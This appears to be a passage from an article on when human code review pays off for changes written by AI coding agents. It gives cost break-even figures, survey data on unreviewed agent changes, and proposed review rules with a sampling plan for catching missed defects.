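A $50 human review that follows a good AI review pays for itself only if a missed defect would cost more than about $42,000. The break-even point from Google's 44 reviews was $1,100, mainly because those reviewers found a bug far more often than a person would after the AI. The break-even point falls if the AI reviewer is worse than assumed or if agents introduce more defects. At a defect rate of 10%, it is about $4,200.

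Open-source projects already seem to review agents' riskier changes more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for people's changes varied much less, from 8% to 14%.

Tests and specifications should get the same review as the code they cover. Customers never run the tests for a checkout, but a wrong expected price in one can let later mistakes in that price through.

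A team could start with these rules:

- An engineer who knows the code reviews any change that touches payments, permissions, personal data, stored records or an interface that other teams use.
- The person who asked for a feature approves its example results, and the agent can't edit them afterwards.
- A change that the team can switch off at once, and that stores no data, needs only tests, an AI reviewer that did not write it, and a staged rollout.
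- If the AI reviewer is uncertain or fails to finish, a person takes over.

The team shouldn't leave reviewers to decide by instinct which changes need closer scrutiny, because 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers don't consistently know. The code-hosting service can enforce much of the first rule by requiring the owner's approval for changes to certain folders. That won't catch a dangerous edit in any other folder, so an agent should look for those too. It should be able to add changes to the list for human review but not remove them. A score that predicts how much discussion a change will cause can't replace these rules, because a dangerous two-line change to permissions may cause none.

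The team also needs to find out which defects it is missing, but only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. The team could have people fully review 300 randomly chosen low-risk changes, which would cost $15,000 at $50 each. If the reviewers found no serious defects, the 3/n rule would put the rate of serious defects below 1%, or below about 1.7% if reviewers overlook 40% of them. If they found several, some of the changes the team treats as low-risk would belong in another category.
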